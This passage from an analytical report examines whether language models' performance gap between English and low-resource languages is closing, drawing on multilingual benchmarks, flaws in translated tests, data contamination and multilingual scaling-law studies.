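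The differences between developers are the strongest evidence that languages won't converge automatically. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scores 0.90 in German, about the same as GPT-5.5, but 0.03 in Tigrinya and 0.09 in Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. Mistral Medium 3.5 with reasoning turned on scores 0.87 in German and no more than 0.07 in Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Quechua, Guarani, Fijian or Dzongkha. If transfer between languages were enough, models this good in German would not be this bad in Tigrinya. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic must be doing something that the others aren't. It could be using more text in these languages, larger models or better post-training, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

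The gap also looks large when measured in time. GPT-4o averaged 0.83 in the high-resource languages in May 2024. Nearly two years later, the best model was still at 0.74 in the low-resource ones. The lag in reaching 0.83 is therefore at least 23 months and still growing, though in languages without "he" and "she", models may never reach that score on this test.

### Grammar that models get wrong

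In M-GATE's second task, a model reads one sentence and says whether it contains a grammar or spelling mistake. For each language, three professional linguists, all native or near-native speakers, wrote sentences meant to fool models, using features that English lacks. One incorrect Fijian sentence, about eating a fish, uses the form of "eat" that takes no object. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models got it wrong and the other two linguists approved it. The final set for each language has 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences, picked from the hardest.

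The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning chance performance. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reach 0.36, or about 68% right answers. Of the 53 models, 29 score zero or below even at their best setting. However, the linguists picked these sentences because models failed on them. When Burkert and colleagues tested the same models on a sample of ordinary mistakes not selected for difficulty, they scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

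This task can't show whether the language gap is closing, because the sentences and their difficulty differ from language to language. Most models do no better than chance in Japanese and Polish, and most beat chance in Nepali and Kinyarwanda, but that doesn't mean they know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese. Within a single language, newer models tend to score higher. Burkert and colleagues show this for Nepali, with a lot of scatter around the trend.

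The task does show that models are more likely to miss an error than to raise a false alarm, since they flagged only 45% of the faulty sentences. Burkert and colleagues suspect this is because native speakers make many of the same mistakes in the text that models learn from. When developers use such models to write or grade training text in low-resource languages, the errors the models miss will pass to the next generation.

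## Do the tests that show narrowing measure the right thing?

Most of the evidence for a narrowing gap comes from round-trip translation and from multiple-choice tests translated from English. These tests can overstate the gap users would notice, because bad translations and faulty marking lower scores in other languages. They can also understate it when the questions require neither local knowledge nor writing, or were in the models' training data.

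### Gaps that come from the test itself

Since 2022, developers have used MGSM to compare models' maths ability across languages. It consists of 250 school word problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Google researchers tested 11 models on it. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but, oddly, only 80.0% in French. The other ten models also did worse in French than in English, usually by ten points or more.

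One cause was the marking. A short program picks the final number out of each reply, and the widely used version assumes English punctuation, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. It also marked answers in Bengali numerals as wrong, and Google's Gemma models often used them. The other cause was mistranslation. One German question had lost the word "not", so it asked how many girls were in a scout group instead of how many were not.

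The researchers rewrote the marking program, corrected the questions and repeated the test. The table gives some of the results, with scores in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Language | Score before | Score after | Gap with English before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 80.0 | 98.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | French | 82.4 | 98.8 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
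| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | French | 88.4 | 100.0 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | Bengali | 45.2 | 91.2 | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Telugu | 78.8 | 90.0 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | Swahili | 75.6 | 81.2 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

For GPT-5 in French, the new marking program alone raised the score to 90.0%, and the corrected questions accounted for the rest of the gain. The remaining gap of 1.2 points amounts to three questions. Weaker models still had a real gap, most clearly GPT-OSS in Swahili.

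The near-perfect scores after correction are partly a product of the method. The researchers looked for faults in questions that most strong models had failed, retranslated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated or reworded them if models still failed. This finds bad questions, but it can also make hard questions easy. The problem doesn't affect the gains from the marking program, which changed no questions.

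Faulty questions matter more as models improve. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored about 94% in German before the correction and at least 99.6% after it. Faults in about six questions in a hundred lowered the scores of every strong model, so better models could not have closed the German gap on the old test.

Correcting translations can also lower scores. For *HealMed*, two medical experts reviewed each machine-translated question, and the researchers compared scores on the original and corrected versions. The experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Even so, the corrections changed scores on multiple-choice and similar questions by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with increases on some datasets and decreases on others. On questions with free-written answers, scores were lower on the corrected version in 18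 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The model that graded these answers may have favoured wording close to the literal machine translation. A change of a few points between two model releases therefore means little if the translation changed too.

### Questions about other countries

Claude's Yoruba scores, which came within 1.5% of its English scores, are based on MMLU, a test that centres on American knowledge even in translation. A model can do well on it without knowing anything about Nigeria. Because the test is multiple choice, the model also never has to write in Yoruba.

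Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested how well translated MMLU scores predict scores on questions written locally. They ran 29 models on both kinds of question in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The translated test ranked models much as Swedish university entrance and professional exams did. It also helped predict those exam scores after accounting for each model's size and Swedish reading score. It did not significantly improve predictions for a set of questions about Swedish people and events. Those were also the only questions without answer options, so either the subject or the format could explain the result. All five languages have far more text than Yoruba or Quechua, where the match between translated and local tests could be worse.

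A much larger test separates local from general knowledge. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, about 78% of them previously unpublished, and had GPT-5.5 translate each one into English. They sorted the questions into four types:

- region-agnostic, such as mathematics, with the same answer everywhere
- region-conditional, such as the voting age, with an answer that depends on the country
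- region-anchored, such as a major war, which English reference works cover
- region-embedded, such as a traditional instrument, which mostly local sources describe

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first and last types, averaged over languages.

| Model | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
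|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 65.2 | 69.2 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

On region-agnostic questions, the three strongest models did at least as well in the original language as in English. This is good evidence that, on average, the gap in understanding exam questions has mostly closed for them. The English versions may be an unfairly weak baseline, though, because nobody fully checked the translations and some questions may make little sense in English. The largest subject, with 28,000 questions, is language and linguistics, which can include questions about Yoruba grammar, for example.

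Models remain weaker on local knowledge. The four commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on average on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. For 13.6% of the questions in these two categories, the 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Most of the 23 are open-weight models, so the best commercial ones may answer some of these questions correctly. But when a model gives a Ghanaian useless answers in both Twi and English, the language gap is zero, so a small gap doesn't mean that the model serves people well.

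Native questions have faults too. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, got only 32% right in Galician. Because Galician is very close to Portuguese, faulty questions or answer keys are a likelier explanation than the model's poor Galician. The exams also differ by language, so scores in two languages are not comparable.

### Do larger models have a smaller gap?

If scale closes the gap, larger models' performance should drop less when they switch from English to another language. Romanou and colleagues tested this on region-agnostic questions, so that missing local knowledge would not affect the result. They used 22 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, because developers of closed models don't publish model sizes.

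They fitted a formula for the log-odds of a correct answer. Leaving out terms for the model family, the language and the individual question, it is:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × log(size) + β₂ × L + β₃ × L × log(size)

L is 1 if the question is in its original language and 0 if it is in English. Model size is measured relative to the average, so β₂ is the language gap for a model of average size. β₃ is the important term because a positive value means the gap shrinks as models grow.

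The estimate for β₁ was 0.430, so larger models got more answers right. The estimate for β₂ was −0.371, so the odds of a correct answer were about 31% lower in the original language. The estimate for β₃ was 0.079, with a plausible range from −0.214 to 0.447. At the central estimate, each unit of log size removes about a fifth of the gap. At the bottom of the range, each unit widens the gap by more than half, and at the top, each unit closes it. Romanou and colleagues conclude there is no reliable evidence that scale narrows the gap.

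That result is inconclusive and doesn't show that scale fails to narrow the gap. The published averages lean towards narrowing, as the gap in points is smaller in the largest model than in the smallest in four of the five families with several sizes. In Gemma 3 it falls from 9.2 points with 4 billion parameters to 4.0 with 27 billion, and in Llama 3.1 from 16.3 points with 8 billion to 10.1 with 70 billion. In Apertus, a Swiss family, it is 9.2 points at both 8 and 70 billion. The regression also includes tiny models that probably guess in every language. They show almost no gap, which would mask any narrowing among larger models.

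### Reading the same text in another language

Exam questions test knowledge as well as reading. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, five models read the same 150 articles in different languages, then answered the same English questions in English, so only the language of the articles varied. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

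Scores averaged 0.077 lower than in English, a loss of about 17%. All five models had a gap, ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest English score.

This measure probably exaggerates the loss. The reference answers are in English, and a model that has read the English article can repeat its exact words. A model that has read the Portuguese version has to translate, and may choose a synonym that earns no credit. That would explain why most of the gap already appears in Portuguese, and why it was largest on questions that ask for a detail from the text and smaller on those that require inference.

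The comparison with Portuguese avoids much of this problem, and it still shows a gap for every model, from 0.009 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap was largest in Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon, a language of Benin (0.043), while the models scored higher in Swahili than in Portuguese. A small side experiment with 36 questions and four models suggests that the models understood little in their weakest languages. They averaged 0.285 without any article, and adding one raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.006 in Fon.

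The articles come from Jehovah's Witnesses, who use human translators to publish in more than 1,000 languages. Such publications may make up much of the web text in a language like Fon, so models could do even worse on other writing in it.

### Writing in the language

Translated multiple-choice tests miss most of what goes wrong when a model writes. In *HealMed*, ten models wrote answers to medical questions, and another model graded them from 1 to 5. In English, 10% of answers scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Almost two-thirds of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. But the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, did as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the higher-resource languages. These results suggest that poor writing in Swahili and Zulu is mainly a problem with open and medical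 models, although a grading model may miss errors in Zulu.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a harder test of writing called LiT, short for Lost in Translation. The test has 200 English texts, including abstracts, slang and passages with implied meanings. A model translates each text through four languages in turn (Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic in the African sequence, for example) and then back into English. A judge model compares the result with the original and, starting from 100 points, deducts 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 points. The table shows the percentage that passed.

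| Model | High-resource sequences | Medium-resource sequences | African sequence | South American sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion, reasoning) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 72.7 | 52.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 (235 billion, reasoning) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

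The test's design magnifies the large drop in the last two columns, because each text goes through five translations and errors accumulate. If every step preserved the meaning 90% of the time, only 59% of texts would keep their meaning to the end, which is about Gemini's average for the two low-resource sequences. A single translation by Gemini into Hausa is probably much better than the table suggests. The high-resource sequences are just as long, though, so the difference between the columns is real.

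LiT also shows progress. Gemma's pass rate in the African sequence rose from 2% with Gemma 3 to 60% with Gemma 4, which is only slightly larger. Qwen's rose from 0.5% to 41%, though the newer model is also larger. Neither family made comparable progress in the South American sequence, which includes Quechua and Guarani. Nearly all the models tested are open-weight, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

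Skorobogat and colleagues argue that progress on translated tests mostly reflects better reasoning. Across six open models, scores on a translated maths contest had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a similar English contest, but almost none with user ratings from a public chatbot comparison. LiT scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those ratings. This is a small sample of models, and the ratings covered only seven languages, all high-resource. Better reasoning is still a plausible explanation for some of the narrowing, because a model that improves at maths can score higher on a maths test in Yoruba without getting better at Yoruba.

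### Leaked and solved tests

Public test questions often end up in training data, where a model can learn the answers. This can widen or narrow the measured gap, depending on whether the model can recall those answers in other languages.

Suppose a model can answer 85% of a test's questions in English and 60% in Hausa without having seen them, and half of the questions then leak into its training data in English. If it recalls the leaked answers only in English, its English score rises to 92.5% and the gap grows from 25 points to 32.5. If it also recalls them in Hausa, its Hausa score rises to 80% and the gap shrinks to 12.5 points. In general, when a share *c* of the questions leaks and the model recalls the answers in every language, the measured gap is (1 − *c*) times the true one. Better transfer between languages makes the second case more likely, so newer models could appear to close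 the gap partly because they recall leaked answers.

Evidence suggests that test data leaked into training in one language can inflate scores in others. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examined Bloomz, a model trained on FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. Its translation scores were inflated even for language pairs it had not trained on, if it had trained on other pairs with the same target language. Leaks are also hard to find. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on translated test questions raised English scores without triggering the usual detectors.

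Researchers can check whether test material leaked into training data by rewriting it. *Cultivar* (2026) changed the details in FLORES sentences to suit other places but kept the sentence structure. Two small models, Aya Expanse and Seed-X, lost more than 8 BLEU points, while the other models' scores changed by less than 2. The study found no direct sign that the two had memorised the original sentences, so they may simply have adapted too closely to that style of text.

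Another check is to compare articles published before and after a model's training data ended. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* found a gap of 0.076 for the earlier articles and 0.086 for the later ones. The difference is small and barely distinguishable from chance, but its direction fits the idea that familiar texts hide part of the gap.

Leaks do the most damage in languages with few tests. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, reviewed 242 datasets covering 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, they found that 56% were translated from English. They report that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but the 48 languages they count would be 22% of the 219. For a language with only one dataset, one leak can spoil all the evidence. Most low-resource languages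 have tests for only one to three types of task, usually including translation or sorting text by sentiment, while the best-documented languages have tests for about 14.

Tests that are too easy also hide gaps between languages. Skorobogat and colleagues rate Global-MMLU (the source of the latest Claude scores), MGSM and FLORES-200 as both leaked and too easy for frontier models. They were promoting their own test, but the near-perfect scores support their claim that the tests are too easy.

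### What a sound test of the trend would need

A sound test would start with questions written by native speakers or taken from local exams, so that it covers what local people need to know. To measure the gap, it would also need good English versions of the same questions, translated by people rather than a model. Questions that depend on the language itself, such as grammar questions, would count towards progress in that language but not towards the gap.

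Native questions don't have to be expensive. Romanou and colleagues paid contributors $0.50 to $0.70 per exam question, plus small bonuses. At those rates, 1,000 questions per language would cost about $750 for one language and $75,000 for 100.

Tests of free writing cost more because people have to grade the answers. M-GATE found that models judge grammar poorly in many languages, so native speakers would have to grade at least a sample. They could also record whether a reader could act on each answer, which matters more to a patient or a farmer than whether it sounds natural.

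The questions would have to stay hidden, with new ones added each year to replace any that leak. INCLUDE-2.0 is already public, so it will become less useful for measuring future models. An organisation that developers trust would also have to run the hidden test, and developers would have to agree not to train on the questions it sends to their models.

Finally, the same organisation would have to run the same questions, with the same settings, on every new model, including the cheap ones that most services use. It would need enough questions to tell progress from chance. With 250 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five points, and with 1,000, about two and a half. M-GATE comes closest to this, but it covers only 30 languages and has no questions about local knowledge and no long tasks for agents.

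## Can larger models and transfer make up for missing data?

Developers can spend more on computing power to train larger models, but they can't buy text that nobody has written. If larger models and text in other languages can make up for the missing text, speakers of Yoruba or Fijian will benefit from money that companies already spend on English. If not, the gap that has narrowed on recent tests will stop narrowing for the languages with the least text. Researchers have trained hundreds of small models on different mixtures of languages and compared existing models of different sizes. They found that how much model size and other languages help depends heavily on how much text a language already has.

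### What a scaling law is

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69, and at 25% the loss is 1.39 (the negative logarithm of the probability). A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The standard one, known as the Chinchilla law, is:

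loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted such formulas to models each trained on a single language. The table applies their results to a 2-billion-parameter model trained once on all the text in their collection for a given language, which is 2.8 trillion tokens for English and 770 million for Swahili.

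| Language | E | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited text | Total | Gain from doubling the model | Gain from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Swahili | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.039 | 0.199 |

In English, doubling the model would help more than doubling the text, but in Swahili, doubling the text would help about five times as much as doubling the model. These results are calculated from the fitted formulas, not measured. The Swahili formula is also flawed because its E is zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. Some of the loss that the formula attributes to limited text must be unavoidable, so more text would help less than the table suggests.

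### Counting text in other languages

The Swahili model in the table had no help from other languages. To measure how much other languages can help, Longpre and colleagues, a team from Google and three universities, trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters in 774 runs. They used MADLAD-400, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl text in more than 400 languages, and tested the models in 48 of them. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

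Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces D with "effective data":

effective data = S(target language) + τ₁ × S(language 1) + τ₂ × S(language 2) + τ₃ × S(language 3) + τ_other × S(all other languages)

S adjusts each amount of text for repetition. Each τ is a fitted weight for how much a token in another language is worth relative to one in the target language. The three languages with their own weights are the ones that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures.

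Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of Catalan, 10 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.1, and 100 billion in other languages with a weight of 0.005. Ignoring repetition, the effective data is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 billion tokens. The other languages have more than doubled the useful text, although most of their tokens count for very little. (The weights are invented.)

Longpre and colleagues tested the law on training runs they had left out of the fitting, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. Counting only the target language gave an R² of 0.70, and adding the other languages raised it to 0.98. For new mixtures of languages, it was 0.66 when all other languages shared one weight and 0.82 when three of them had their own weights. Predicting how well a model will do in Catalan therefore requires knowing which other languages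 it was trained on, as well as how much text, because Spanish and Japanese don't help equally.

### What happens when the text runs out

A 2-billion-parameter model in these experiments read 42 billion tokens in its first 10,000 training steps. That is about 55 times all the Swahili text in the collection, so a model trained only on Swahili would see every sentence again and again. The function S accounts for this. As long as the number of tokens read, D, is no more than the number of unique tokens, U, every token counts in full. Beyond that:

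S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

The fitted number λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 1, training on the text three times would count as training once on 1.86 times as much unique text, and further repetition could never raise that figure above 2.

For each language, Longpre and colleagues plotted how model size and data should grow together to make the best use of computing power. The curves for six languages ran almost parallel, so Hindi and Swahili don't seem to be inherently harder to scale than English. But the Hindi and Swahili curves turned upward at the end, where the models were training on repeated text and each improvement took more computing power. English has 360 times as much text as Hindi, so it can scale much further before reaching that point.

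Starting from an existing multilingual model also helps. At 2 billion parameters, a multilingual model trained further on one language outperformed a model trained from scratch until the training budget reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. In Swahili, that would mean training on the whole collection at least 187 times. For low-resource languages, adapting an existing model, as Microsoft's researchers did for Chichewa and Māori, is almost certainly better than training from scratch.

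### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mix of the target and a partner, then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs ÷ tokens the one-language model needs)

A score of zero means that the two-language model needed twice as many tokens in total as the one-language model, and therefore the same amount of text in the target language. A positive score means that adding the partner language reduced the amount of target-language text needed, and a negative score means that it increased that amount.

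They measured these scores directly among ten well-documented languages and estimated the rest of their 38-by-38 table from how further training in one language changed a multilingual model's loss in another. Sharing a script was the best predictor of a high score, followed by belonging to the same language family. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. In a table of 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Transfer can also be one-sided, since across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely correlated with how much it was helped in return.

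Both averages are negative, but this is weaker evidence against convergence than it appears, because the ten languages measured directly all have billions of tokens, and a model with plenty of German text has little to gain from Russian. Transfer helps more where text is scarce, as in the Apple experiment by Sedova and colleagues. Urdu and Pashto are exceptions, as both had clearly negative scores with every partner.

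Transfer improves with model size. As models grew, helpful language pairs became slightly more helpful, and harmful ones, such as English for Chinese, came closer to neutral. Longer training made little difference. This fits the finding that the larger Claude model shared more of its features between languages than the smaller one did.

### The curse of multilinguality

To measure the curse of multilinguality, the drop in performance as a model of fixed size takes on more languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models on evenly balanced mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and added the number of languages, K, to the formula:

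loss = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the amount of text per language. As languages are added, the loss due to limited model size grows slowly (fitted φ = 0.11), while the loss due to limited text falls slightly (fitted ψ = −0.04) because text in one language helps the model learn others.

Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a summary for developers that is also called *ATLAS*, turn this into a rule. A model that serves twice as many languages equally well needs 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total. Since 1.66 ÷ 2 = 0.83, each language needs only 83% as much text as before. For four times as many languages, the rule applies twice:

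- parameters: 1.18 × 1.18 ≈ 1.39 times as many
- total text: 1.66 × 1.66 ≈ 2.76 times as much
- text per language: 2.76 ÷ 4 ≈ 69% as much

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling the number of languages, which takes 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens, requires about 1.96 times the compute. Training two separate models, each for half the languages, would require twice the compute of training one of them. Combining them therefore saves 17% of the text per language but almost no compute.

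A 17% saving with each doubling of the number of languages is far too small for languages with very little text. Suppose a model serves 50 languages with a billion tokens each, and a developer wants to serve 1,600 languages equally well. After five doublings, each language would still need about 39% as much text, or 390 million tokens. That is half of all the Swahili in MADLAD-400, and most languages have far less text than Swahili. The example goes well beyond the 50 languages tested, and the rule ignores repetition, which would make the shortfall worse.

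### A rival law

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, had proposed a simpler law, in which a language family's loss depends only on its own share of the training text, p:

loss = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

Researchers trained more than 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages in five groups. When they held the share of Romance languages fixed and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic languages, the loss on Romance languages hardly changed. When they instead divided Indian languages between two groups, more text in one group reduced the loss in the other. They concluded that transfer happens mostly within language families.

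The exponent γ shows how much a family suffers from having a small share. It was highest for their Indic group (0.131) and lowest for the Germanic one (0.068), so halving the share raises the loss by about 9.5% in the first and 4.8% in the second. (Four of the eight "Indic" languages, including Tamil and Telugu, actually belong to the unrelated Dravidian family.)

The two laws lead to different predictions:

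| Change in training | He and colleagues | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Russian text with English, keeping the Spanish share fixed | No change in Spanish | Spanish changes if English and Russian have different weights |
| Make the model larger | A small share raises loss by the same percentage as before | Adding languages does less harm |
| Repeat a language's text many times | Repeated text counts as new | Repeated text counts for less and less |

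For the language gap, the second row matters most. If He and colleagues are right, larger models will predict every language better, but the relative penalty for having a small share will remain. Longpre and colleagues tested both laws on their own runs. For multilingual models larger than those used in the fitting, their law had an R² of 0.89, while He and colleagues' law had an R² of −0.65, which is worse than always predicting the average. Longpre and colleagues chose the tests and the data, which gave their law an advantage, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

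*ShapleyLaw* (2026) also disputes the idea that transfer stays within language families. It compares two models of the same size, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish in different proportions, and their losses in Chinese differed markedly. Different shares of Chinese could explain some of the difference under either law. But Japanese is unrelated to Chinese and borrowed many of its characters, so transfer between them would fit the finding that script matters more than family.

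The two teams disagree less than it seems, since both found little benefit from unrelated languages when text is plentiful. He et al. also used models of at most 1.2 billion parameters, and transfer is weakest at that scale.

Their experiments also show how much rebalancing the training mixture can help. When each language group's share matched its supply of text, Indic languages made up 8% of the mixture, and the largest model's loss on them was 41% higher than that of a model trained on Indic languages alone. Raising the Indic share to 30% cut that gap to 22% but widened the gap for Germanic languages from 10% to 16%. Cohere made this kind of trade-off with Tiny Aya, though it works only for languages with enough text to fill a larger share.

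The models behind these laws have at most about 8 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. The laws also predict loss on web text, not performance on tasks. A model could get better at predicting Swahili news articles without getting better at solving problems in Swahili, and post-training can change how well it solves those problems without adding any Swahili web text.

### What predicts arithmetic scores

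The arithmetic study by Enevoldsen and colleagues measures ability directly, using open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated that increasing model size by one standard deviation, or about 3.6 times as many parameters, adds 1.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in the amount of web text adds 0.77, and turning on step-by-step reasoning adds 0.67. A one-standard-deviation increase in grammatical distance from English, based on 103 features such as word order, subtracts 0.25.

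By these estimates, doubling a model's parameters improves the odds of a correct answer about as much as having 15 times as much web text in the language. That supports the convergence view, because a developer can double a model's size far more easily than find 15 times as much Marathi text.

Larger models also depend less on web text. One standard deviation more web text is worth 0.77 in a model of average size, about 7 billion parameters, and about 0.50 in a model with 3.6 times as many parameters. Part of that 0.27 reduction is a ceiling effect. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only models that scored below 90% in English, the value at average size was 1.03 and the reduction was 0.19. That reduction was still clearly different from zero, unlike the estimate from the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected.

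These estimates lead to very different forecasts. If the first trend continued in a straight line, the amount of web text would stop mattering at around 300 billion parameters. If the second did, it would take several trillion. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, because the largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters.

Increasing model size did not reduce the penalty for grammatical distance from English, whether or not the strongest models were included. But distance is closely correlated with token counts (0.8), so part of the penalty may come from tokenizers that split text in distant languages into many tokens, a problem developers can fix.

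The table shows the effect of model size within one family, Gemma 3. Scores are in per cent, and the odds ratios are calculated from them.

| Parameters | English | Average of 14 other languages | Marathi | Odds ratio, English to average | Odds ratio, English to Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 55.6 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 416 |
| 4 billion | 87.1 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 12 billion | 95.4 | 87.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
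| 27 billion | 96.5 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The average gap fell from 39 points to 6, but the odds ratio did not improve beyond 4 billion parameters. In Marathi, the weakest language for every Gemma 3 model, the odds ratio kept falling.

Making a model larger cannot make up for text that a developer leaves out of its training data. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is about 90% English, scored 90.1% in English but only 57.5% on average in the other languages. Gemma 3 is slightly smaller and scored 33 points higher in those languages. The two models differ in other ways too, but OLMo 2's gap between English and the other languages shrank only from 48 points to 33 as the model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. EuroLLM has a much smaller average gap, at 7 points, but this is partly because its larger version scored only 63% in English.

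### Where the mistakes happen

Enevoldsen and colleagues looked for the correct numbers at each stage of the models' answers and found that the gap between languages grows during the calculation. An extra standard deviation of web text added about 0.3 to the log-odds of using the right numbers from the question, about 0.4 for the intermediate results and more than 0.7 for the final answer. This counts against the idea that reasoning carries over intact, because the gap should then appear only in reading the question and stating the answer. Some of this growth would occur anyway, since early errors tend to spoil later steps.

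Some of the gap also comes from the models not following instructions. They had to put the final answer in a box, and did so in 94.5% of cases in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. An unboxed answer counted as wrong even if the arithmetic was right.

### Predicting an untested language

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested their formula by removing one language at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing scores from the language's web text, its distance from English and how its text splits into tokens. The predictions were off by 3.2 points for a language's average score and by 6.0 points for a particular model's score in that language. Adding results from ten question templates in the language reduced these errors to 2.4 and 4.2 points.

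The method predicts well which languages are hard, but is much worse at predicting which models will do poorly in them. Language traits explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the variation in individual models' results in particular languages. For example, several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted. This makes the method less useful for a clinic choosing a model. The 15 languages all have far more web text than Fijian or Quechua, so nobody knows whether the method would work for those two.

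### Grammar with and without text

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) covers languages with much less text. Its test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Gemma 3 got right before post-training.

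| Language | Tokens in Common Crawl | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Over 100 billion | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Estonian | 1 to 100 billion | 76.7 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Northern Kurdish | 10 million to 1 billion | 71.0 | 80.9 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Northern Sami | 10 million to 1 billion | 66.1 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 74.1 |
| Komi-Zyrian (Russia) | Up to 10 million | 58.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
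| Erzya (Russia) | Up to 10 million | 56.5 | 54.5 | 50.4 | 51.7 |

Larger models made up for much of the missing text in Northern Kurdish, where the gap with English fell from 28 points to 8. Komi-Zyrian gained 12 points, but Erzya stayed near chance. A larger model can make better use of a little text, but it apparently needs some to learn from. Most of the gains came before models reached 12 billion parameters. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, so a model that passes may still write badly.

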